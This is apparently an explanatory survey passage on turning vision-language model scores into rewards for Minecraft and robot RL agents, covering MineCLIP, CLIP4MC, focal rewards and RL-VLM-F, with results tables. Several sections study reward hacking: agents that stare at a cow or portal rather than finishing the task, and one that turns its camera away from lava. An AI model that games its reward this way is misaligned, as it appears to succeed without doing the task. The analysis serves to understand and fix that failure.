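MineCLIP has 150 million parameters, and the agent needs a score at every step. Encoding all 16 frames in the window each time would repeat work, since 15 of them were also in the previous window. The team therefore stored each frame's embedding, so that each step required only encoding the new frame and running the aggregator, which takes much less compute. The agent's policy also took MineCLIP's frame embedding as its input, so the same encoding was used for both the reward and the policy.

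The team used self-imitation to learn more from each episode. A buffer stored every successful episode, plus any episode whose return was well above the average of those already stored. Training alternated between PPO and copying the actions in the buffer, and sampled successful episodes more often. Self-imitation made learning faster and more stable, but an unsuccessful episode that MineCLIP scores too highly can enter the buffer, and the agent then learns to copy it.

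The quality of MineCLIP's scores also dropped sharply on jerky video. PPO tries actions at random, which makes the camera jerk about, while people's gameplay videos are mostly smooth. To reduce the jerkiness, Fan and colleagues added a small penalty for changing the action probabilities too abruptly from one step to the next.

### From a match probability to a reward

To score an attempt at shearing a sheep, MineCLIP compares the video with "shear a sheep" and with other prompts such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". It returns the probability P that the correct prompt is the best match. The standard reward, which Fan and colleagues call Direct, is

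r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where N is the number of prompts. A model that guessed at random would give each prompt a probability of 1/N, so the agent earns only the excess over a guess. Suppose that P = 0.40 and N = 32. Then 1/N is about 0.03, and the reward is about 0.37. If P were 0.02, the reward would be 0. *FOUNDER* (2025) still used this formula three years later when it trained a MineCLIP agent as a baseline.

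Fan and colleagues compared Direct with two alternatives on the animal tasks. Naive pays P itself, and Delta pays the change in P since the previous step. The success rates with the attention version were:

| Task | Direct | Naive | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

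The gap between Direct and Naive is surprisingly large for such a small change. The team uses the cut-off at zero because probabilities below chance are very uncertain, so Naive partly rewards noise. Naive also gives a small reward for almost any behaviour, which may encourage the agent to prolong the episode.

On programmatic tasks, the agent also received a bonus when the simulator confirmed success, so the results on those tasks show how well MineCLIP guides an agent towards a goal that code can check. MineCLIP was the sole source of reward only on the creative tasks.

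### The 2022 results

Fan and colleagues trained one agent for each group of four tasks and repeated the training with three seeds. The table gives the average success rate in per cent and the spread between seeds. The hand-written reward is the dense one that uses privileged state.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Hand-written reward | Ordinary CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0 |
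| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0 |
| Combat a spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 0 |
| Combat a zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 0 |
| Combat a zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0 |
| Combat an enderman | 0 | 0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0 |
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | – | 26.3 ± 32.6 |
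| Find an ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | – | 9.9 ± 14.1 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | – | 0 |
| Lay a carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | – | 0 |

The last four rows are creative tasks, and MineCLIP itself determined whether the agents had succeeded at them. An agent that had learned to exploit an error in MineCLIP's scores could therefore get a high success rate on these tasks, so the first eight rows are stronger evidence.

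In those rows, the attention version matched or beat the hand-written reward at milking and hunting cows, without access to the simulator's distances. It did far worse with sheep. Fan and colleagues concluded that the two rewards are comparable because a statistical test across the eight tasks found no significant difference (p = 0.40). But with only eight tasks and large gaps in both directions, the test was very unlikely to find one. It is fairer to conclude that MineCLIP worked well on some tasks and badly on others, and the averages are not enough to explain why.

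The large spreads show that training was unreliable. The milking result of 64.5 ± 37.1 would fit two runs with success rates near 90% and one near 12%. The ocean-finding result would fit one run that nearly always succeeded and two that nearly always failed. Someone who trained only one agent could easily have concluded that the method solves the task, or that it does not work at all.

The averaging aggregator almost never succeeded at tasks with animals, but it did better than the other aggregator at fighting zombies and finding portals. Frame order may matter more for using a tool on an animal than for getting something into view.

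Ordinary CLIP failed on every programmatic task, even combat with spiders, which agents with only the sparse reward often defeated. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's creatures look so different from real animals that CLIP's score misled the agent and was worse than no guidance.

A further experiment suggests that some of the failures came from the training rather than the tasks. The team collected successful episodes from the earlier training and taught a single new agent to imitate them on all 12 tasks. It sheared sheep in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 12.1% before, and milked cows in 91.5%. Its success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to 46.8%, and it still never beat an enderman, presumably because there were few or no victories to copy. The match score was much more useful to an agent that already had related skills. When the team continued training this agent with the MineCLIP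 reward on a new task, hunting a pig, its success rate rose from 1.3% to 46.0%, while an agent trained from scratch with the same reward and the same amount of practice never succeeded.

MineCLIP has done considerably worse in some later comparisons, including the one by Chen and colleagues.

### Why watching a cow can pay better than milking it

A match score measures how much the screen looks like the goal, so the agent can often score well without completing the task. For example, a video of an agent standing in front of a cow with a bucket matches "milk a cow" fairly well, even if the agent never milks the cow.

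Suppose that watching the cow earns 0.3 per step, that the discount factor is 0.99 (the value Fan and colleagues used), and that an episode lasts 500 steps unless the agent collects the milk, which ends it. An agent that only watches the cow earns

0.3 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹⁹) ≈ 29.8

Another agent watches for 100 steps, then milks the cow and receives a bonus of 10. It earns about 19.0 for watching, and the bonus is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7, for a total of about 22.7. The agent that never does the task has the higher return, so training favours it.

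Acting faster makes things worse. If the agent milks the cow at step T, its total is

30 − 20 × 0.99ᵀ

which increases with T. An agent that finishes at step 50 earns about 17.9, and one that finishes immediately earns 10. The best policy is to stare at the cow until the very last step and then milk it, for a gain of less than 0.1 over not milking it at all.

Fan and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour when they used the raw probability as the reward for finding a Nether portal, a doorway to another part of the game. The agent could learn to stare at the portal from a distance without moving closer. The humanoid pose tasks do not have this problem, because the task is to hold the pose.

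### Thresholds, larger bonuses and rewards for change

A threshold removes the reward for partial matches. With 32 prompts, a reward of 0.3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.33, so under the rule of Baumli and colleagues with β = 0.5, the agent would get no reward for watching the cow. However, the reward becomes sparse again and no longer guides the agent towards its first success. The threshold also has to separate watching from milking. If a close view of the cow pushes P above β, the episode ends with the full reward even though the agent hasn't milked the cow.

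A larger success bonus keeps the guidance. With a bonus of B, the total for milking the cow at step T becomes

30 + (B − 30) × 0.99ᵀ

If the bonus B is more than 30, the agent earns a higher total by finishing earlier. A bonus of 50 at step 100 brings the total to about 37.3, compared with 29.8 for watching. In general, the bonus has to exceed the reward per step divided by 1 − γ. MineCLIP's reward is always below 1, so a bonus of 100 is enough for any score at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, it would have to be 1,000. Even a very large bonus has no effect until the agent first succeeds by chance. It also requires a reliable success check, which creative tasks lack.

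The third remedy is to reward a change in the match, as Delta does. Walking up to the cow might raise P from 0.03 to 0.33, which pays 0.3 in total. Standing there afterwards pays nothing. Delta is close to the potential-based bonus described earlier, with P as the potential:

P_new − P_old = (γ × P_new − P_old) + (1 − γ) × P_new

The first part is the potential-based bonus, which cannot make loitering worthwhile. The second part still rewards the agent for a good view, but at γ = 0.99 it is only a hundredth of P, so the incentive to stand and watch is a hundred times weaker.

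Fan and colleagues used Delta for the four creative tasks, where it guided the agent better towards things that stay in one place. In the comparison of the three formulas, it failed almost completely on the animal tasks. One likely reason is that a cow can wander in or out of view, which changes P whatever the agent does. The difference between two noisy scores is also noisier than either score, and the real progress in a single step is tiny.

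Zhang and colleagues combine a reward for progress with a bonus that grows as the match approaches completion. The agent receives this bonus at every step it spends near the goal, so if success ends the episode, the agent can again have an incentive to stay near the goal instead of reaching it.

All three remedies change only how the score is converted into a reward. If a distant cow scores as high for "milk a cow" as one within reach, no formula based on the score can guide the agent toward the cow. To address this, CLIP4MC, a later Minecraft model, is trained to give higher scores as the agent gets closer to its target.

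## Making the match score rise as the agent approaches its target

MineCLIP tends to give a high score whenever a cow is on the screen, but the score does not reliably rise as the agent walks towards it. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) gives an example in which an agent is trying to milk a cow. The agent was closer to the cow at each of frames 25, 35 and 45, but the MineCLIP reward went from 0.86 to 0.57 to 0.60.

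The fault matters most in hunting. Milking a cow takes one use of the bucket, but killing one takes at least two hits, and the cow flees after the first, so the agent has to catch up with it again. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*, Cai, Wang and colleagues found that agents using the MineCLIP reward succeeded in at most 1% of episodes at hunting cows, hunting sheep and collecting wood. They attributed this to the reward not being consistently higher when the agent was nearer the target. Chen and colleagues later tested how often models correctly identified which of two screenshots was closer to the goal of hunting a cow. MineCLIP was right 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but it was built to score video, not single images.

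Rewarding the agent only when the score reaches a new high for the episode does not solve this. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) used this rule with MineCLIP, so the agent could not collect reward by standing still. But if a distant view of the cow has already set the high, walking closer earns no reward.

### Cleaning the video data

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, tried to correct the score itself. Their model, CLIP4MC, has the same architecture as MineCLIP but different training. They first built a cleaner dataset from the same YouTube collection, in four stages:

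1. **Transcripts.** YouTube's automatic captions overlap, contain misheard words and lack punctuation. The team transcribed the audio again with the speech recogniser Whisper and added punctuation with another model.
2. **Keywords.** They selected passages by keyword, as Fan and colleagues had, but centred a 16-second clip on the middle of each passage instead of on a random moment.
3. **Scene changes.** A clip may show a player chopping a tree and then switching items. An algorithm divided each clip into three parts with similar frames, and the team kept the part that matched the text best.
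4. **Correlation.** From 1.28 million pairs, they kept half, preferring clips in which the thing named in the text looked largest. If too few clips showed a named thing, they filled the remaining places with the pairs that had the highest MineCLIP similarity.

This left 640,000 pairs, as many as MineCLIP had. The last two stages rely on the official MineCLIP, so some of its mistakes probably remain in the new data.

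### Estimating the size of the target

Nobody had labelled how large the cow was in each frame, so the team extracted this from MineCLIP too. The image encoder divides a frame of 160 × 256 pixels into 160 square patches, and normally combines them into one embedding. Following a method called MaskCLIP, the team changed the encoder's last block to output an embedding for every patch, without any retraining. To find a cow, they then

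- compared each patch with the word "cow" and with all the other names on their keyword list,
- kept the patches where "cow" scored highest and the similarity was at least 0.295, and
- drew the smallest rectangle around the largest connected group of these patches.

Jiang and colleagues measure the target's size as the rectangle's share of the frame and use it to estimate the agent's progress on the task. They reason that an agent usually has to find its target and approach it before doing anything else. Area on the screen falls with the square of distance, so a cow that fills 2% of the frame from six blocks away fills 0.5% from twelve.

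### Swapping matched and mismatched pairs

The team first used the sizes to give pairs with a small target less weight in training, but this failed. A weight changes how strongly training pulls a clip and its text together, but not how closely they match when the loss is lowest. If the loss for a pair is −w × log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct match, it is lowest at P = 1 for every positive weight w. A cow on the horizon can therefore end up matching "cow" as well as one right in front of the agent.

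CLIP4MC's training changes the labels instead. When the target in a clip is small, the procedure sometimes swaps the clip with a random one from the same batch, so that the text's supposed match is a clip of something else. The probability of a swap is

P_swap = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − size share ÷ τ)

With the threshold τ at 2%, the value the team used, the formula gives:

| Target's share of the image | Probability of a swap |
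|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.375 |
| 1% | 0.25 |
| 1.5% | 0.125 |
| 2% or more | 0 |

A simplified case with two clips shows the effect. If q is the probability of a swap, the average loss is

−(1 − q) × log P − q × log(1 − P)

which is lowest at P = 1 − q. For a cow that fills 0.5% of the image, the best value of P is therefore 0.625. It rises to 1 as the cow grows to 2%, which gives the agent a reason to walk towards it.

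Capping the swap probability at 0.5 protects clips of activities like digging, which may have no visible target. Even at that rate, each text is paired with its correct clip much more often than with any other single clip in a large batch. Swaps stop once the target fills more than 2% of the frame, which is only about three of the 160 patches. Beyond that size, training no longer pushes the score to rise, so the method mainly improves guidance from a distance.

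### CLIP4MC's results

Jiang and colleagues trained agents with PPO on eight tasks, using the same reward formula as the standard MineCLIP agent. They multiplied this reward by 0.1 and added 100 for success. An agent that only watches an animal therefore receives less than 10 in total, so failures in these experiments can't be explained by watching being rewarded more than success.

The table gives success rates in per cent after one million steps, averaged over four seeds, with standard errors. The middle column is for MineCLIP retrained on the cleaned data without swaps.

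| Task | CLIP4MC | MineCLIP, cleaned data | Official MineCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.5 ± 2.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 73.2 ± 1.8 |
| Combat a spider | 85.8 ± 0.9 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 82.7 ± 2.5 |
| Combat a zombie | 70.4 ± 8.3 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 57.4 ± 3.7 |
| Hunt a cow | 39.8 ± 2.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 11.6 ± 11.1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 45.9 ± 7.2 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 28.5 ± 16.7 |
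| Hunt a pig | 30.6 ± 8.4 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 26.1 ± 3.5 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

CLIP4MC made almost no difference to milking and shearing but helped with all four hunting tasks, as we would expect if the old score didn't guide the agent while it chased an animal. Part of the gain is that results were more consistent across runs. The official model's 11.6 ± 11.1 for hunting a cow could come from one run that learned the task fairly well and three that learned nothing, whereas CLIP4MC's small standard error means that all four runs learned it to a similar degree.

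The swaps appear to matter more than the cleaning for cows, and about as much for pigs and chickens. The cleaning also sped up learning. Halfway through training, agents sheared sheep in 47.5% of episodes with the cleaned data and 21.7% with randomly sampled clips, but the gap shrank to three percentage points by the end.

The comparison somewhat favours the new models. Jiang and colleagues trained each one for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version that did best on the reinforcement learning tasks, which they could not do with the official MineCLIP. They also left out self-imitation, which may partly explain why the official model scored so far below the 83.5% that Fan and colleagues reported for hunting cows.

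To check that the score had changed as intended, the team compared rewards with the cow's estimated size over 5,000 steps of hunting. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, 0.66 for MineCLIP trained on the cleaned data and 0.62 for the official MineCLIP model. But the sizes came from the same kind of estimate used to train CLIP4MC, so errors in that estimate would not lower the correlation much.

### Rewarding the target's area directly

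The reward can also depend directly on how large the target appears. Jiang and Lu, who had both worked on CLIP4MC, did this with the official MineCLIP, without retraining it. GPT-4 first identifies the target object, such as "sheep" for the task "harvest wool". The patch method then gives each patch a probability of showing that object. A patch counts as 1 if the probability is at least 0.2 and no other common Minecraft word fits better, and as 0 otherwise.

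The reward, which they call the focal reward, is the average of these values over all patches after multiplying each by a weight:

weight = exp(−(vertical offset)² ÷ 2σ₁² − (horizontal offset)² ÷ 2σ₂²)

The offsets are distances from the centre of the image, and σ₁ and σ₂ are a third of the image's height and width, respectively. A patch at the centre has a weight near 1, one halfway up the left edge has about 0.37, and one in a corner has about 0.15. The agent therefore receives more reward when it faces the target, as it must to hit the animal. The weights also stop the agent from keeping two cows in view without approaching either. In a test with two target animals, removing the weights reduced success at hunting cows from 67.0% to 14.5%.

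In the milking episode described above, the focal reward rose from 0.029 to 0.046 to 0.071. Jiang and Lu then trained agents on four hunting tasks, again with four seeds and one million steps:

| Task | Focal reward | MineCLIP reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 71.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 68.8% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Hunt a pig | 58.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Hunt a chicken | 29.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

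These rates are higher than CLIP4MC's, but the set-ups differ. Episodes lasted 200 steps here and 500 for CLIP4MC, and the MineCLIP reward had a weight of 1 instead of 0.1. At a weight of 1, an agent can get almost as much reward from watching an animal as from the bonus of 100 for killing it, which may have hurt the MineCLIP agents' performance.

The focal reward can create the same problem. With the weight of 5 that Jiang and Lu used, a value of 0.071 gives the agent about 0.36 per step, or at most 36 in total. A cow that filled a large part of the screen could give it more than 100. Raising the weight to 50 made hunting worse, perhaps for this reason.

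Jiang and Lu also checked the reward against true distance, which they took from the simulator only for this check. Across the four animals, the rank correlation was between −0.70 and −0.84 for the focal reward and between −0.37 and −0.59 for MineCLIP (a perfect measure of closeness would give −1). MineCLIP's score therefore also tracks distance, but with much more noise. Since animals out of view counted as infinitely far away, both sets of correlations partly reflect whether the animal was on the screen.

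### Tests on unseen objects

MineCLIP can be prompted with the name of any object, so the patch method should work for animals the agent has never hunted. To test whether an agent could use this, Jiang and Lu gave its policy the map of patches as an extra input and trained it to hunt cows, sheep, pigs and chickens. They then told it to hunt llamas, horses, spiders and mushroom cows, with no further training. A second agent learned to milk cows, shear sheep and gather flowers and leaves, and then had to shear mushroom cows and collect water, sand and dirt. For comparison, other agents received the target's name or the whole instruction as an embedding.

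| Input that identifies the target | Hunting, trained | Hunting, unseen | Harvesting, trained | Harvesting, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of patches | 50.0% | 48.1% | 75.6% | 40.8% |
| Target's name | 16.6% | 11.5% | 73.2% | 16.7% |
| Whole instruction | 16.1% | 12.1% | 70.4% | 19.7% |

The harvesting results are more informative than the hunting results. All three agents did about equally well on the harvesting tasks they were trained on, but only the agent with the map kept much of its skill on new ones. In hunting, the agents without the map had hardly learned the original tasks. On the unseen hunting tasks, 93% of the kills by the agent with the map were the right animal. All the agents trained on the focal reward, so the differences between them are evidence for the map as an input, not for the reward.

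Minecraft's blocky graphics also cause problems for general-purpose object detectors, which might otherwise be a simpler option than modifying MineCLIP. In a small test on screenshots, the detector Grounded SAM found 14 of 24 objects and the patch method found 22.

### Target size as a reward for robots

Robots with a moving camera can use the same idea. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to reach for objects, using the share A of the image that the target's mask covers:

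R = 2 ÷ (1 + exp(−10A)) − 1

For small targets this is about five times A, which strengthens the weak signal from far away. The arms learned about as well as they did with a reward based on true distance. The team also subtracted 1 at every step. Since R is never above 1, the agent can't gain by lingering near the object and always does better by finishing sooner.

On a real robot arm, the result depended on the object detector. The arm learned to reach its targets within 60,000 steps with Detic, but never learned the task with Grounding DINO, which often detected objects that were not there and led the arm to pursue them.

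The best position for the target in the image also depends on the robot. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) rewards having the object near the top centre of a wrist camera's image, because the grippers fill the bottom half.

### Goals that size does not measure

A target behind a hill takes up no space in the frame, so the score doesn't help the agent find it. *OVSegDT* (2025), a system for navigating to named objects, adds a reward for reducing the true distance to the target, which requires a simulator. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) use only images in *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*. Their method zooms in on many parts of the current frame, as if the agent were walking there, and MineCLIP scores each simulated video. Because MineCLIP was trained on players' videos, it can give a higher score to a mountainside for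 "mine iron ore" even when no ore is visible. Li, Wang and colleagues note that the method does not suit tasks whose reward is more complex than approaching an object.

The focal reward also does not depend on the verb in the task. "Milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" have the same target, so they have the same focal reward. Only the success bonus distinguishes them, and creative tasks have no such bonus.

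When the task is to avoid a danger such as lava, the reward has the wrong sign because it grows as the agent gets closer. Reversing the sign would reward the agent for moving away, but also for turning the camera away. The diamond-hunting agent turned its camera in this way when its reward code penalised having lava in view.

In crafting tasks, an object's size on the screen doesn't indicate progress at all. An agent that needs wood for a pickaxe may have to leave the crafting table to find a tree, so the table looks smaller even though the agent is making progress. Once the agent has the materials, its progress shows in its inventory.

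Building is harder still, because the target does not exist at the start. Jiang and Lu give building a house as an example of a task with no clear target object for their method. If the programmer chose "house" as the target anyway, an agent near a village could earn reward by walking up to an existing house, and an agent in an empty field could earn it by placing a few blocks that look like a wall and standing close to them.

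The task of digging a hole has a target word, "hole", but agents still behaved differently depending on the reward. Agents that Jiang and Lu trained with the focal reward kept digging downwards, while those trained with the MineCLIP reward tended to dig out one block, then stand beside the shallow hole and look at it. Both groups dug a hole, and neither reward specified how deep it should be.

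## Training a reward model on a VLM's comparisons of two images

To reward an agent for digging a deep hole, a researcher can ask a generative VLM which of two screenshots shows the deeper hole. The question can also specify an action, a danger to avoid or a style of building, which a reward based on a target's size on the screen cannot capture. The VLM answers in words, but the agent needs a numerical reward at every step. A widely used solution is to collect thousands of these comparisons and train a reward model to score the preferred images higher.

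### Why compare instead of score

The researcher could also ask the VLM to score each image instead of comparing two. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, tried this on simulated robot tasks, using scores between 0 and 1. On a drawer-opening task, the reward model trained on these scores gave 0 to every frame, even in a run where an expert opened the drawer fully. The team suspects the VLM had scored most of the training images at 0, so the network fitted them best by always predicting 0. A comparison can still separate two images that would both score 0 if the drawer is slightly further open in one of them.

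People also find comparing easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, so its judges compared video clips. In a test with a simulated judge that made no mistakes, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better on robot tasks than one that learned from exact scores, probably because the size of the true rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

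Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) make a case for scores in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. They point out that a comparison carries little information, that the VLM has to process two inputs for each label, and that it often reports a difference between two equally bad attempts. They had Gemini rate single attempts on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", and their agents outperformed those trained with earlier VLM rewards. However, nearly all the early attempts were bad, so the reward model tended to predict "bad" for everything until the team included every rating in each training batch. Comparisons largely avoid this imbalance because the VLM can still prefer one of two bad attempts.

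The better format may also depend on the model. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which tests VLMs as judges of generated videos, Gemini 3.1 Flash was competitive at scoring videos but more than ten percentage points behind at comparing them. The paper recommends comparisons for choosing between close candidates and scores for training reward models.

### Human judges and NetHack messages

In Christiano and colleagues' system, the agent trained on rewards from the current reward model while people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

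The team also found that the comparisons have to continue during training. In a test where the simulated judge compared only early behaviour, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Clips were also much more useful than single frames, which would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same result. Many VLM methods still use single frames. Chen and colleagues do so because they consider VLMs less reliable with videos or longer series of images in complex scenes.

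*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) replaced the human judges with a language model, Llama 2, in the dungeon game NetHack. The game displays a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, for example when the player kills a monster. Llama 2 read pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. *Motif* then trained a reward model on these choices and kept the reward model fixed while the agent learned.

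They set the reward to zero below a threshold, to remove some of the noise from mistaken choices, and reduced it each time the same message reappeared in an episode, so that the agent could not keep collecting it for one event. Agents trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both this reward and the game's own found the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on that task without human demonstrations.

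Motif requires a game with text descriptions of its events. When an agent sees only images, such as the Minecraft screen, a VLM has to make the comparison.

### Turning comparisons into numbers

Christiano and colleagues, Klissarov and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all fit their reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives image A the reward r_A and image B the reward r_B, the predicted probability that the judge chooses A is

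P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, this probability is 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1.22), or 69%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. For clips, r is the sum of the rewards over all frames.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log P(the image that the judge chose)

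In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the judge chose A and 1.17 if it chose B. Training therefore widens the gap between the two rewards slightly if the judge chose A, and narrows it by a larger amount if the judge chose B. After many comparisons, the reward model assigns high rewards to images that usually win.

Some comparisons end in a tie. For a tie between A and B, Klissarov and colleagues averaged the losses for the two possible preferences, −½ log P(A beats B) − ½ log P(B beats A), which is lowest when the two rewards are equal. Wang and colleagues discarded ties, which is simpler but loses the information that the images are about equally good.

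Only the gap between rewards affects the formula, so rewards of 6.0 and 5.2 fit the comparison as well as 1.0 and 0.2. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. This matters when success ends the episode, because an agent that gets a positive reward at most steps can collect more reward by delaying success, like the agent that watches the cow. Christiano and colleagues shifted the average reward to zero and used episodes of fixed length.

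The formula also assumes that a judge hardly ever makes a mistake when the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which limits any predicted probability to 95%. Wang and colleagues' networks output rewards between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 2, which limits the predicted probability to 88%.

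### The RL-VLM-F procedure

RL-VLM-F puts these parts together for images. The researcher supplies a sentence describing the goal, and the system repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the system stores the images. Before there are any labels, the agent explores by seeking out unfamiliar states.
2. At regular intervals, the system draws pairs of stored images at random.
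3. The VLM describes each image and explains whether they differ in terms of the goal.
4. A second prompt gives the VLM its own answer and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if it is unsure or there is no difference. The system discards pairs labelled −1.
5. The reward model, a group of three small networks, trains on all the labels collected so far.
6. The system recalculates the rewards for all stored experience with the updated reward model.

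The last step matters because SAC, which trains the policy, reuses old experience. Without this step, SAC would learn from a mixture of rewards from different versions of the reward model. PPO doesn't need this step because it doesn't keep a store of old experience.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with these limits on the number of comparisons:

| Task | VLM | Pairs per round | Steps between rounds | Maximum pairs |
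|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, push a ball into a goal, sweep a cube into a hole | Gemini Pro | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Gemini Pro | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Straighten a rope, move a glass of water | Gemini Pro | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Fold a cloth | GPT-4V | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

The RL-VLM-F paper compared its method with the direct VLM scores described above and with similarity rewards from CLIP and BLIP-2, another image–text model. On the drawer, ball and cube tasks, it also compared the method with similarity rewards from the video model RoboCLIP. RL-VLM-F outperformed all of these on all seven tasks. Other agents were trained on comparison labels computed from the simulator's own reward function, and their performance should be close to the best that comparisons can achieve. RL-VLM-F matched or beat these agents on every task except folding the cloth,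 where the VLM's usage quota allowed only 500 comparisons.

It beat them at sweeping the cube into the hole. The hand-written reward for this task includes a term for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do. The goal given to the VLM was only "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". This wording is almost a reward formula, so the researchers still did some of the reward design.

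The set-up was also easier than Minecraft. The policy received exact positions from the simulator, and only the reward model worked from images. In the drawer, ball and cube tasks, the team started the gripper close to the object, moved the camera to show the object clearly and made the robot transparent. In Minecraft, the policy and the reward model both have only the agent's own view.

### How often the VLM picks the right image

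Wang and colleagues checked the VLM's labels against the simulator's reward. The VLM was right more often than wrong on every task, and its accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. The reward model's training labels are therefore reliable when one image shows a closed drawer and the other an open one, but much less reliable when the two images are frames taken moments apart.

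Chen and colleagues tested ten models on 100 pairs of images for each of their ten tasks. The second image was an improvement in half of the pairs, so guessing gives 50%. The accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Six control and robot tasks | Combat a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70–91 | 82 | 78 | 80 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60–81 | 64 | 62 | 66 | 66 |
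| Phi-3.5 Vision | 52–69 | 63 | 90 | 90 | 66 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 53–79 | 59 | 61 | 62 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny | 50–56 | 85 | 68 | 66 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50–76 | 64 | 59 | 72 | 64 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 32–61 | 59 | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50–52 | 50 | 50 | 54 | 50 |
| CLIP | 7–67 | 50 | 62 | 64 | 59 |
| MineCLIP | – | 45 | 56 | 55 | 39 |

Gemini was the only model that did well on every task. Many of the open models scored close to chance on several tasks, though Phi-3.5, which has only about four billion parameters, did best at milking and shearing. The test counted "unsure" as a vote against the second image, so a model that always answers "unsure" gets exactly 50%, and Gemma may have done something like this. CLIP scored 7% on opening the drawer. It consistently preferred the wrong image, which is worse for training than guessing.

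With only 100 pairs per task, a score of 76% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The table also mixes results from different prompts. With the single prompt that Chen and colleagues used when training agents, Gemini's accuracy ranged from 58%, for moving a glass of water, to 91%.

### Step-by-step prompts

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to have the VLM describe the images before choosing. They compared this step-by-step prompt, which resembles the one in RL-VLM-F, with a direct request for a label. For two of the models, they also tried a simple yes-or-no question about whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal. Averaged over the ten tasks, the accuracy was:

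| Model | Direct | Step by step | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 79% | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56% | 68% | – |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 57% | 67% | 62% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 61% | 58% | 64% |

Describing the images first helped GPT-4.1 nano and MiniCPM considerably but slightly hurt Phi-3.5. Gemini's average barely changed, though its accuracy rose from 73% to 87% at judging the ball task and fell from 82% to 62% at judging fights with a spider. Phi-3.5 scored 90% for milking with the yes-or-no question but 66% with the step-by-step prompt.

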